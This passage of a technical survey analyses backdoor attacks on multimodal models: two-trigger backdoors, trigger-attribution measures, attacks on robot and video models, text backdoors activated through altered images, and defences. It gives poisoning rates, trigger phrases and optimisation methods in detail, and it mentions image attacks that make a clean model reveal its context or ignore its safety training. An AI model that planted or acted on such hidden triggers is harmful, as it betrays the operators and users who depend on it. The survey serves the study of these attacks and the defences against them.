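If every poisoned example contains both triggers, answering "wallet" whenever the word is present fits the training data as well as requiring both the word and the patch, so nothing in training favours requiring both. The network learns fastest from the clearer signal, here the word, and once it answers "wallet" reliably, too little error remains for it to learn to use the patch.

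A toy example shows how the relative strength of two triggers' signals can determine whether either works alone. Suppose the network needs more than 6 points of evidence to override its normal answer, and training stops once the two triggers together supply 10. Each trigger supplies its signal strength multiplied by a weight. In a one-layer network whose weights start at zero, each training step raises a trigger's weight in proportion to its signal strength, so its points are proportional to the square of that strength. If the word's signal is three times as strong as the patch's, the word supplies 9 points and the patch 1, so the word alone is enough. If the signals are equally strong, each trigger supplies 5 points, and neither is enough alone. In Han and colleagues' speech recogniser, as in the second case, neither trigger was effective alone after joint training.

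Walmer and colleagues forced the model to use both triggers, a word and a patch, by dividing the altered examples into three equal parts. The first part contains both triggers and the answer "wallet". The second contains only the word and the third only the patch, both with the correct answers. A network that responds to the word alone therefore makes errors on the second part.

To make a patch that the detector will not miss, the attacker chooses an object and an attribute, such as purple flowers, and adjusts the patch until the detector detects that combination in as many regions as possible. The patch then has a strong, consistent effect on the features that reach the answering network.

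The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over eight models per row, with 1% of the dataset altered.

| Patch | Single-trigger examples in training | Word and patch | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | no | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain magenta | yes | 78.47 | 22.69 | 0.05 |
| Optimised | no | 99.99 | 98.15 | 0.02 |
| Optimised | yes | 98.29 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

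Without single-trigger examples in the training data, the attack looks almost perfect, but the patch contributes nothing. When these examples are added, the word alone still activates the backdoor in nearly a quarter of cases if the patch is plain. Only the optimised patch produces a true two-key backdoor, which needs both triggers. Models with this backdoor had 60.70% accuracy on clean inputs, against 60.75% for models without a backdoor.

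Walmer and colleagues also trained models with one trigger each. The plain patch succeeded 61.21% of the time, the optimised patch 97.28% and the word 100%. The optimised patch is therefore nearly as effective as the word when it is the only trigger, but it has almost no effect alone if it always appeared with the word during training. Testing each trigger in a separate model would not have revealed this.

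The plain patch works better when more of the data is poisoned. When the attacker altered only 0.1% of the dataset, the two-key attack with a plain patch succeeded 66.7% of the time with both triggers and 45.1% with the word alone. With the optimised patch, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time with both triggers and 1.3% with the word alone. Patches cut from photographs of real objects did poorly, often worse than plain colours, so an attacker could not just use a picture of real purple flowers.

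The results also held across 240 two-key models with ten network designs and four detectors. The attack succeeded 77% of the time on average with plain patches and 92% with optimised ones. Networks that were better at the normal task tended to rely less on the word. With the same detector and optimised patches, the word alone activated the backdoor 12.2% of the time in the smallest network and 7.2% in the largest.

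### Searching for both triggers at once

Trigger-reconstruction methods such as Neural Cleanse fail against a two-key backdoor when they search only one modality, because even the exact trigger word has no effect without the patch. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for both triggers together.

For each possible answer y, the defender looks for a word w and a feature change δ that minimise

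the average of −log p_y(q + w, D(x) + δ)

over a small set of clean pictures x and questions q. Here D(x) stands for the detector's features, and p_y is the probability that the model gives to answer y. At each step, the search adjusts δ a little in the direction that reduces the error. A word can't change gradually, so the search uses the gradient to estimate which word in the vocabulary would reduce the error most, and switches to it. It stops after 15 steps, records the remaining error and moves on to the next answer. In a backdoored model, one answer should end up with an error close to zero.

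The search changes the detector's features instead of the picture because the detector may not mark a region where the defender puts a random patch, and the search then has no gradient to follow. Sur and colleagues tried forcing the detector to mark the patch, but this also failed. They got the best results by adding δ to all 36 regions.

To judge from the remaining error whether a model is backdoored, they trained a simple classifier on models already known to be clean or backdoored. The table gives the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

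| Type of backdoor | Search for a word | Search for a visual trigger | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Across all two-key models, the joint search scored 0.92, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse and 0.48 for TABOR. It did worst on models with optimised patches, which are also the ones that most reliably require both triggers.

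Searching in two modalities gives the defender more ways to force an answer, even in clean models. The share of inputs that the reconstructed triggers redirected barely distinguished backdoored models from clean ones (AUC 0.53). Only the error left after the search was useful for this, and some clean models also had errors near zero, so they looked backdoored. To train the classifier, the defender needs models already known to be clean or backdoored. Sur and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

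### Measuring each trigger's contribution

When both triggers are present, a high success rate does not show which one caused the output. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, propose two measures and apply them to InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The attacker wants the model to produce a fixed target image, such as a cat. Each attack pairs an object in the picture with a word or phrase in the text: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", or a stop sign with "latte coffee".

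The backdoor score v compares the model's output with two references:

v = similarity to the attacker's target − similarity to the clean output

Wang and colleagues calculate similarity from CLIP's vectors for the images. A negative score means the output is closer to the clean result, and a positive score means it is closer to the target. They measure v for the same input with no trigger (v₀), only the image trigger (v_I), only the text trigger (v_T) and both triggers (v_IT).

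Each trigger's contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could join. With two triggers, there are only two orders, so the contributions are

φ_I = ½(v_I − v₀) + ½(v_IT − v_T)

φ_T = ½(v_T − v₀) + ½(v_IT − v_I)

The second measure, the interaction, is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

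interaction = v_IT − v_I − v_T + v₀

Suppose the scores are −0.50 with no trigger, −0.49 with the image trigger, 0.46 with the text trigger and 0.46 with both. The image trigger adds 0.01 alone and nothing when the text trigger is present, so its average contribution is 0.005. The text trigger adds 0.96 alone and 0.95 when the image trigger is present, so its average contribution is 0.955. The two contributions sum to 0.96, the full rise from −0.50 to 0.46. The interaction is the image trigger's effect with the text trigger minus its effect without it, or 0 − 0.01 = −0.01.

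The contributions are ambiguous without the interaction, as two other made-up backdoors show.

| Backdoor | v₀ | v_I | v_T | v_IT | φ_I | φ_T | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominates | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.955 | −0.01 |
| Either trigger is enough | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.96 |
| Both triggers are necessary | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | +0.96 |

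The triggers in the last two backdoors receive equal credit, but the backdoors work in opposite ways. When either trigger alone is enough to produce the target output, adding the second changes nothing, so the interaction can be negative even if the triggers don't interfere with each other.

The experiments covered 18 settings: three trigger pairs, three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%) and two ways of poisoning. In "AND" poisoning, every altered example had both triggers. "OR" poisoning used three groups of altered examples, one with the image trigger, one with the text trigger and one with both, and the poisoning rate was each group's share of the dataset. All the altered examples had the attacker's target as their output.

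The text trigger dominated in every setting. Its contribution ranged from 0.7376 to 1.0036, while the image trigger's ranged from 0.0040 to 0.1404. The interaction was always negative, between −0.2185 and −0.0056.

The image trigger's effect when it is alone equals φ_I minus half the interaction. For the eyeglasses, this is between 0.18 and 0.23, roughly a fifth of the full effect. When the text trigger is also present, the eyeglasses add at most 0.07. The negative interactions therefore come mostly from the limit on how close the output can get to the target.

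Even the eyeglasses' modest effect may not all be due to the backdoor. The model's normal task here is to return the face unchanged, so without a backdoor it would still reproduce the eyeglasses, and the result would differ from the clean output and score higher. Wang and colleagues show a case in which the eyeglasses alone produced the target, so the backdoor causes some of the effect. Running the same inputs through a clean model would measure the part that isn't due to the backdoor.

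The AND results are expected from Walmer's experiments, since none of the training examples showed that one trigger alone should fail. The OR results are more surprising, because the model hardly responded to the image trigger even though it had trained on examples in which that trigger alone led to the target. In models trained with only one kind of trigger, image triggers succeeded 61% to 78% of the time and text triggers 99.6%, so the image triggers were strong enough to learn.

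Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals, and that the model discards fine image detail when it combines the two inputs. Short training may also have contributed. Most models trained for 4,000 steps of 16 examples, so at a 5% rate they processed about 3,200 examples with only the image trigger. The error on those examples would have stayed high until the model learned the image trigger, so longer training might have reduced the imbalance.

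The task also favours the text trigger. To return a face unchanged, the model must copy the picture and can ignore the caption. An image trigger has to stop this copying, while a text trigger comes through an input the model otherwise hardly uses. The result comes from one model, one dataset of faces and one fine-tuning method, and could be different for an editing task in which the instruction matters.

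### Models that answer in text

*BackdoorVLM* finds the same imbalance in two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmark tests five attacker goals, including a fixed refusal, an added sentence and a harmful answer. Its 1% poisoning rate means 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones.

The table gives the percentage success rates for the refusal with the text trigger alone, the image trigger alone and both together. "Noise patch" pairs a patch of random noise with a made-up word. "VL-Trojan" pairs an optimised patch with an optimised string of letters.

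| Attack | Model | Both triggers in every poisoned example | Single-trigger examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | LLaVA | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 79.1 / 0.0 / 81.7 |
| Noise patch | Qwen | 99.8 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 / 93.6 |
| VL-Trojan | LLaVA | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 9.3 / 0.0 / 98.8 |
| VL-Trojan | Qwen | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 5.8 / 0.0 / 98.4 |

Single-trigger examples again made the model require both triggers, provided it could detect the patch. The exception was LLaVA with the noise patch. In other tests in the benchmark, when the noise patch was the only trigger, LLaVA did not learn it at all for this goal at a 1% poisoning rate. The dominance of text in this case is therefore weak evidence of how the triggers compete, because the model could probably learn only the text trigger.

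Raising the poisoning rate to about 5% changed this. The next table shows percentage success rates on LLaVA for three image triggers without a text trigger. The last two goals are to call a car a banana and to describe the *Mona Lisa* whatever the picture shows.

| Goal | Noise patch, 1% / 5% | Sine pattern, 1% / 5% | Blended image, 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.0 / 99.0 | 0.0 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 99.4 |
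| Added sentence | 0.0 / 98.3 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 93.5 / 97.3 |
| Harmful answer | 32.3 / 99.7 | 31.0 / 66.1 | 95.4 / 96.4 |
| Banana for car | 17.1 / 71.7 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 70.2 / 77.8 |
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.6 / 65.4 | 8.6 / 92.3 | 93.8 / 98.1 |

At 5%, the patch and the sine pattern became reliable for most goals but not all, so the benchmark's statement that every image trigger achieved consistently high success is too strong. The blended image, which covers the whole picture, was already within seven points of a single trigger word on every goal at 1%. It was much weaker on Qwen, where it produced the refusal 64.3% of the time.

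These models were trained with their vision encoders frozen, which is common practice but makes image triggers harder to learn. In the benchmark, training all of LLaVA instead raised the noise patch's success rate at the *Mona Lisa* goal from 59.5% to 98.4%, with the same 5% poisoning rate. Part of text triggers' advantage therefore comes from freezing the vision encoder.

More training makes an image trigger more effective when it is the only trigger in the poisoned examples, but apparently not when those examples also contain a text trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, the noise patch on its own became effective for goals such as refusal over five passes through the data. In models trained with both triggers, the image trigger's success rate when tested without the text trigger stayed near zero throughout.

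### Robots and video generators

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models that choose movements from camera images and written instructions. The attack makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. The image trigger is a popcorn container in the scene, and the text trigger is the word "magic" between asterisks. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded 66.68% of the time with the text trigger, 46.21% with the image trigger and 58.40% with both. These figures are averages over three models and four sets of simulated tasks.

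The text trigger succeeded more often than the image trigger in all 12 combinations of model and task set. The largest difference was for the OpenVLA model on the LIBERO-Goal task set, where the text trigger succeeded 100% of the time and the image trigger 5.3%. The tasks in that set share a scene but have different instructions, so the model already has to rely on the words to choose its movements.

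However, these figures compare models trained separately with each kind of trigger, so they show that text triggers are easier to plant, but not which trigger controls a model trained with both. The finding that a second trigger makes the attack less effective is also less certain than the averages suggest, because using both triggers did better than text alone in four of the 12 combinations. For one model, π₀-fast, two tables for the same setting give average success rates of 48.23% and 43.20%, so some of the difference may come from variation between runs or from a reporting error.

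Text triggers have a much smaller advantage over image triggers when the attacker wants a simpler behavior. In the same benchmark, an attack that only makes the robot open its gripper succeeded 88.25% of the time with an image trigger, 94.92% with text and 93.5% with both.

In *BadVideo*, a text trigger controls a generated video. The attacker fine-tunes a text-to-video model on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of them poisoned. The model still produces the scene in the prompt, but may split an offensive word between frames or turn a peaceful scene into an unsettling one. Human viewers found the attacker's content in up to 92.3% of videos from LaVie and 93.5% from Open-Sora. The models evidently learned the trigger even though their text encoders stayed frozen. Since only the text input carries a trigger, the study can't show whether a text trigger would override one in another modality.

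### Does text dominate by nature?

Most of this evidence suggests that text controls the output because text triggers are easier to learn under the usual training conditions. A rare word is the same token each time, while a patch passes through an encoder or detector that may never have learned to represent it. Image triggers work much better when they cover the whole picture, when the attacker optimises them or when the vision encoder is trained too. *Hidden in the Noise* showed that sound triggers for audio language models also vary widely in strength, so a trigger's modality is not enough to predict how well it will work.

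Two results fit this explanation less well. Walmer's optimised patch was almost as effective as the word when each was trained in a separate model, but had almost no effect after joint training. In Wang's OR experiments, the image trigger stayed weak even though it had its own training examples. Both results may reflect how quickly a model learns each trigger, which a final success rate doesn't measure. Alternatively, these models may give text more control over their output however well they have learned the image trigger, which would be plausible for models trained to follow written instructions.

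The most direct test would tie each trigger to a different output. An attacker could use separate examples to train a model to answer "wallet" when the patch is present and "umbrella" when the word is present, until both triggers worked almost every time. The tester would then present both triggers together. If the model usually answered "umbrella", the text trigger would have priority even though the model had learned both. Repeating the test with the answers swapped would rule out a preference for one answer.

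Another test would make the image trigger easier to learn than the text trigger. Every poisoned example could pair a picture blended over the whole image with a text trigger that is hard to learn, such as a formal tone. If ease of learning decides which trigger controls the output, the image trigger should. If the text trigger still controlled the output, even though it was slower to learn in a separate model, the cause would have to be how the model uses text. None of the studies discussed here ran either test.

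Which input dominates matters less when the attacker controls only the image and would train the model with an image trigger alone. Text dominates in jointly trained models, but that doesn't protect the operator in this case, because no text trigger competes with the image trigger.

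## Whether a backdoor planted through one input can be activated through another

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an attacker could alter an image so that it activates a backdoor planted through text. Text backdoors are easy to plant, and this could make them useful to an attacker who can only send images to a system whose operator writes the prompts. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in May, Runhe Wang and colleagues plant a backdoor with one kind of input and activate it with others. In *Under the Skin*, published in October, Jiawen Wang and colleagues start with models that already have a text backdoor and try to activate it through images. If these attacks work reliably, keeping one input free of poison is not enough, because these models do not make a separate prediction from each input, as late-fusion models do.

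### Why the source of a vector may not matter

The connector turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many language models then apply the same calculations to these vectors as to those for the words in the prompt.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a backdoored model refuses to answer whenever one of its input vectors is close to (9, 1), the vector for the trigger word "BadMagic".

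| Input | Vectors from the photo | Vectors from the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of cats, ordinary question | (2, 5), (3, 4) | (1, 7), (4, 6) | "two cats" |
| Same photo, question with trigger word | (2, 5), (3, 4) | (1, 7), (4, 6), (9, 1) | refusal |
| Altered photo, ordinary question | (8.8, 1.1), (3, 4) | (1, 7), (4, 6) | refusal |

The last row shows a cross-modal activation. The model has never trained on a triggered photo, but it responds to the vector the same way whether the vector comes from a word or a picture. The attacker has to find a small change to the photo that produces such a vector.

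This is harder than the example suggests, because image and text vectors usually occupy different parts of the shared embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. The gap makes accidental activation unlikely, but the attacker must also move the image's vectors a long way.

### A backdoor in the connector

Runhe Wang's group retrained only the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. The poisoned examples were a single image, sound or caption and 49 slightly altered copies of it, all paired with the reply "This is a backdoor". They made up 10% of the connector's training examples. The retrained connector maps these examples to a small region of the shared space, and the language model gives that reply to any input mapped there. To activate the backdoor, the attacker alters another input until the connector maps it to the same region.

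The language model did not change, so vectors in that region would have produced the same reply before the attack. The poisoned connector only makes the region easier to reach.

The group used images, sounds and text to plant and activate backdoors in PandaGPT and NExT-GPT. For ChatBridge, whose connector extracts information from each modality in a different way, it used only images and sounds because text bypasses the connector. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the whole target phrase.

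| System | Connector poisoned with | Altered image | Altered sound | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | sound | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | sound | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | image | 100.0 | 61.0 | – |
| ChatBridge | sound | 89.0 | 100.0 | – |

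In tests on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, attack success rates reached 99.9% when the backdoor was planted and activated through the same modality. When the modalities differed, nine of the 12 success rates were above 95%. None of the tests used video.

Only the image results come from altering inputs an attacker could send. For text, the researchers altered the encoder's vectors directly and did not look for a sentence that would produce the altered vectors. For sound, they altered the audio features, so an attacker would still have to turn those features into a working recording.

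The image attacks also depend on fairly large changes. In the results above, each pixel could change by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of eight levels, altered images activated backdoors planted through sound or text only 1.5% to 33% of the time, compared with 73% to 92.5% for backdoors planted through images. The modality gap probably explains much of this difference. In PandaGPT, clean images started furthest from the region planted with sound, and that pair also had the lowest success rate.

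Unaltered inputs never produced the target phrase in PandaGPT, and the quality of its image captions hardly changed. These tests covered only the modality used for poisoning. The attack pairs the altered input with the prompt used during poisoning, so it might work less well if the operator chose a different prompt.

### Text backdoors activated through images

Jiawen Wang's group fine-tuned 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families on text alone. They used four target behaviours: refusing to answer, insulting the user, answering harmful requests and labelling every film review negative. Combining these with four text triggers gave 16 backdoors per model, or 208 in total.

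The hypothesis is that a trigger's content matters more than its position, so the backdoor should activate if the trigger's vector appears anywhere in the input, including among the image's vectors. The main experiments test this by directly replacing some of the image's vectors with trigger vectors. An attacker who can only submit an image cannot do this, so the experiments test the hypothesis but not the full attack.

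To compare backdoors of different strengths, the group calculates a relative improvement. Let s₀ be the success rate without a trigger, s_T the rate with the text trigger and s_I the rate with the trigger in the image. When the image trigger raises the success rate,

relative improvement = (s_I − s₀) / (s_T − s₀)

A score of 1 means the image trigger works as well as the text trigger. If the image trigger lowers the success rate, the group divides the change by s₀ instead. For one refusal backdoor in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B), the success rate was 28.5% without a trigger, 100% with the text trigger and 86.5% with the image trigger, which gives a score of (86.5 − 28.5) / (100 − 28.5), or about 0.81.

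Relative improvement can make a weak backdoor look impressive. The study's headline claim is that moving the trigger to the image improved attack success by up to 330%. This figure appears to come from a backdoor in Gemma-3 (4B) whose text trigger succeeded only 18.5% of the time on prompts about ordinary photos. Inserting ten trigger vectors into the image raised the success rate to 80%.

The raw success rates vary widely. The table shows the percentage of ordinary photos that the models refused to describe. Each cell gives the rate with no trigger, with the trigger in the text, and with trigger vectors in 10% of the image's positions.

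| Model | Trigger "BadMagic" | Trigger "Discussing 2024" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 1 / 100 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | 71.5 / 100 / 99.5 | 58.5 / 100 / 1.5 |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | 0 / 100 / 20 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | 24.5 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 89.5 |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 39.5 |
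| InternVL-3 (14B) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen-2-VL (2B) | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 99 / 100 |
| Qwen-2-VL (7B) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (3B) | 82 / 100 / 100 | 10.5 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (7B) | 7 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 2 |

Some models refused to describe any photo, even without a trigger. They had learned the backdoor from text alone, and it evidently no longer depended on the trigger once the input included a picture. The group left 26 of the 208 backdoored models out of its analysis because they were always triggered or gave empty or non-English replies.

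The published results for ordinary photos cover the refusal and insult backdoors. They include 89 combinations of model and backdoor that had usable results and did not already show the target behaviour every time without a trigger. Trigger vectors in the image raised the success rate in 67 of these combinations, including 32 where it rose by at least 50 percentage points. In the other 22, the rate stayed the same or fell.

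These results support the hypothesis for only some backdoors. The phrase "Discussing 2024" always appeared at the start of the prompt in training. Through the image, it succeeded no more than 2% of the time in seven of the 13 models. A phrase consists of several vectors, which may have to be in the right order or place to activate the backdoor.

### From inserted vectors to real images

The group also searched for altered photos that would activate eight of the backdoors, using 100 photos for each. One search tried to match the known trigger's vector, while the other tried to produce the unwanted reply directly, without using the trigger. The table compares the results of both searches with those for inserted vectors, in percent. "None" means the search ran out of time or found no working image.

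| Model and target behaviour | Trigger | Inserted vectors | Altered photo, aimed at trigger | Altered photo, aimed at reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B), insult | "BadMagic" | 100 | none | none |
| Gemma-3 (4B), refusal | "BadMagic" | 100 | 4 | none |
| InternVL-3 (1B), insult | "BadMagic" | 68.5 | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 (2B), refusal | "Discussing 2024" | 89.5 | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 (8B), refusal | "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 65 | 4 | none |
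| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B), insult | "BadMagic" | 100 | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B), insult | "BadMagic" | 79 | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), refusal | "OpenAI" | 83 | 100 | 100 |

The attack with real images is much less reliable than the experiments with inserted vectors suggest. In three models, inserted vectors activated the insult backdoor at least 79% of the time, but the search found no image that did. Knowing the trigger helped in some cases, and it reduced the computation needed for each search step because the step could skip the language model. For the largest LLaVA model, a step needed about 1/22 as much computation.

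The study's feasibility proof does not show whether a working image exists, because it assumes that the hypothesis is true and that the image encoder and connector are invertible (can be run backwards). The attacker could then use the trigger's vector to work out an image that produces it. Real encoders generally can't be inverted, because different images can produce the same vector and some vectors may not correspond to any image. The group acknowledges that exact inversion is usually impractical, so it searches for an approximate match.

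*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for caution. It reports that the modality gap kept images from getting close enough to a text prompt's vectors to affect a model's behaviour much. However, the paper confirmed this earlier finding only informally, and the finding concerned whole prompts, whereas a single trigger word may be an easier target.

### Models that keep images separate

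The hypothesis applies to models that use self-attention on one combined sequence, where image and word vectors pass through the same layers. In a cross-attention design, the language model receives image information through separate layers, so it may not recognize a word's vector placed among the image's vectors.

Jiawen Wang's group tested one such model, Llama 3.2 (11B). Trigger vectors in the image didn't activate any of eight backdoors, no matter how much of the image the group replaced. Some of those backdoors were too weak for their failure to be strong evidence, but three worked 100% of the time through text. The result fits the explanation, although testing one model isn't enough to show that every cross-attention design is safe.

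### Would a clean model respond too?

Altered images can also control models that have no backdoor. Bailey and colleagues made a clean LLaVA model produce chosen text, reveal its context, ignore its safety training or repeat false information. Each type of attack had a success rate above 80%. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) gives examples of altered images and sounds steering clean versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT.

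Neither 2026 study appears to have run the same altered inputs through a clean copy of the model, which would isolate the backdoor's effect. In a related test, Runhe Wang's group made new altered inputs for PandaGPT with its original connector, aiming directly for the phrase "This is a backdoor". The attack succeeded with 81.5% of images, 98.5% of sounds and 99.2% of text inputs.

The backdoor gave an attacker almost no extra success across modalities. Poisoning the connector with an image raised attack success by 18 points for altered images, but by only 0.7 points for sounds and 0.2 points for text. Across PandaGPT's six cross-modal pairs, attack success was higher with the backdoored connector than with the clean one in three pairs and lower in the other three, with an average difference of about 0.1 points.

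The comparison shows that an attacker could get similar results without planting a backdoor, but it does not rule out that the backdoor has an effect. The inputs prepared for the poisoned connector might fail on a clean one, since they are meant to reach a region that only the poisoned connector associates with the phrase. A test with smaller changes could show whether the backdoor makes the attack less visible.

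The cross-modal attack needs a new alteration for each input, so it lacks an advantage of ordinary backdoors, in which one trigger works on many inputs. A single alteration meant to work on every input to the clean system succeeded 0% of the time for images and sounds, while a fixed patch planted through the connector succeeded on 66.8% of images.

Jiawen Wang's group appears to have no clean-model control. Its search aimed at the reply also used the backdoored models, so it can't show what would have happened without the backdoor. Inserted trigger vectors are less likely to cause a refusal in a clean model than images optimised to produce one, but replacing part of an image could still disrupt the reply. Inserting the vectors of a harmless word instead would test for this.

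### What the attacker has to know

In the connector attack, the attacker publishes the poisoned connector and so already has its weights. If the encoder is also public, the attacker can prepare altered inputs on a private copy without access to the victim's system. The attack would probably weaken if the victim retrained the connector or encoder. In the text-backdoor attack, the attacker needs the full model's weights, the original trigger and the reply it produces, even if someone else planted the backdoor.

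These requirements give an attacker less reason to plant a backdoor, because an attacker who has all the weights can also search for an image that controls the clean model. The backdoor may save computation, but it has to survive until someone deploys the model.

An attacker may not always need the model's weights to move an input across the modality gap. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) alters images and sounds to match chosen inputs in other modalities, including on ImageBind, the encoder in PandaGPT. It also describes an attack on Amazon's proprietary Titan embedding that does not use the weights. That attack changes what an input resembles and requires no backdoor, so it doesn't show that an attacker could find a hidden trigger without the weights.

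### Defences and their cost

Runhe Wang's group first tried to disrupt altered images with JPEG compression, blurring and fewer colour levels. Some settings worked well against an attacker who did not expect them. Of three reductions in colour levels, one lowered attack success to 0%, but the others left it at 82.0% and 98.9%. When the attacker prepared images with the defence in mind, success recovered to 82.5–93.0% with compression, 97.0–98.0% with blurring and about 99% with fewer colours. The defences also lowered a caption-quality score of about 0.185 by 0.003 to 0.014, or roughly 2% to 8%.

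The group also tried to repair the connector by retraining it on clean data and by pruning it, but reports that existing defences could not remove the threat without a substantial loss of quality. Retraining the encoder or language model might work better, but many users can't afford it. Even a perfect repair would leave the system open to the direct attack that succeeded with 81.5% of images on the clean connector, so a defender also has to deal with altered inputs.

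Checking where a connector comes from takes less effort. The poisoned connectors' weights were very similar to the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A rough inspection might therefore miss the attack, but a user with a trusted copy of the original could find any change by comparing the files exactly.

Jiawen Wang's group suggests cross-attention as a defence, but notes that it can reduce performance and flexibility and that attackers might adapt to it. The group also proposes, but does not test, monitoring how inputs affect one another and checking whether they are consistent.

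Another defence is to reconstruct each input with a generative model before encoding it, which may remove the attacker's changes. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) combines the results from several reconstructions and reports that this reduces the success rate of adversarial illusions on ImageBind to nearly zero. Neither backdoor study tested this defence. A fair test would let the attacker prepare inputs to survive the reconstruction, because attackers defeated the simpler image filters this way.
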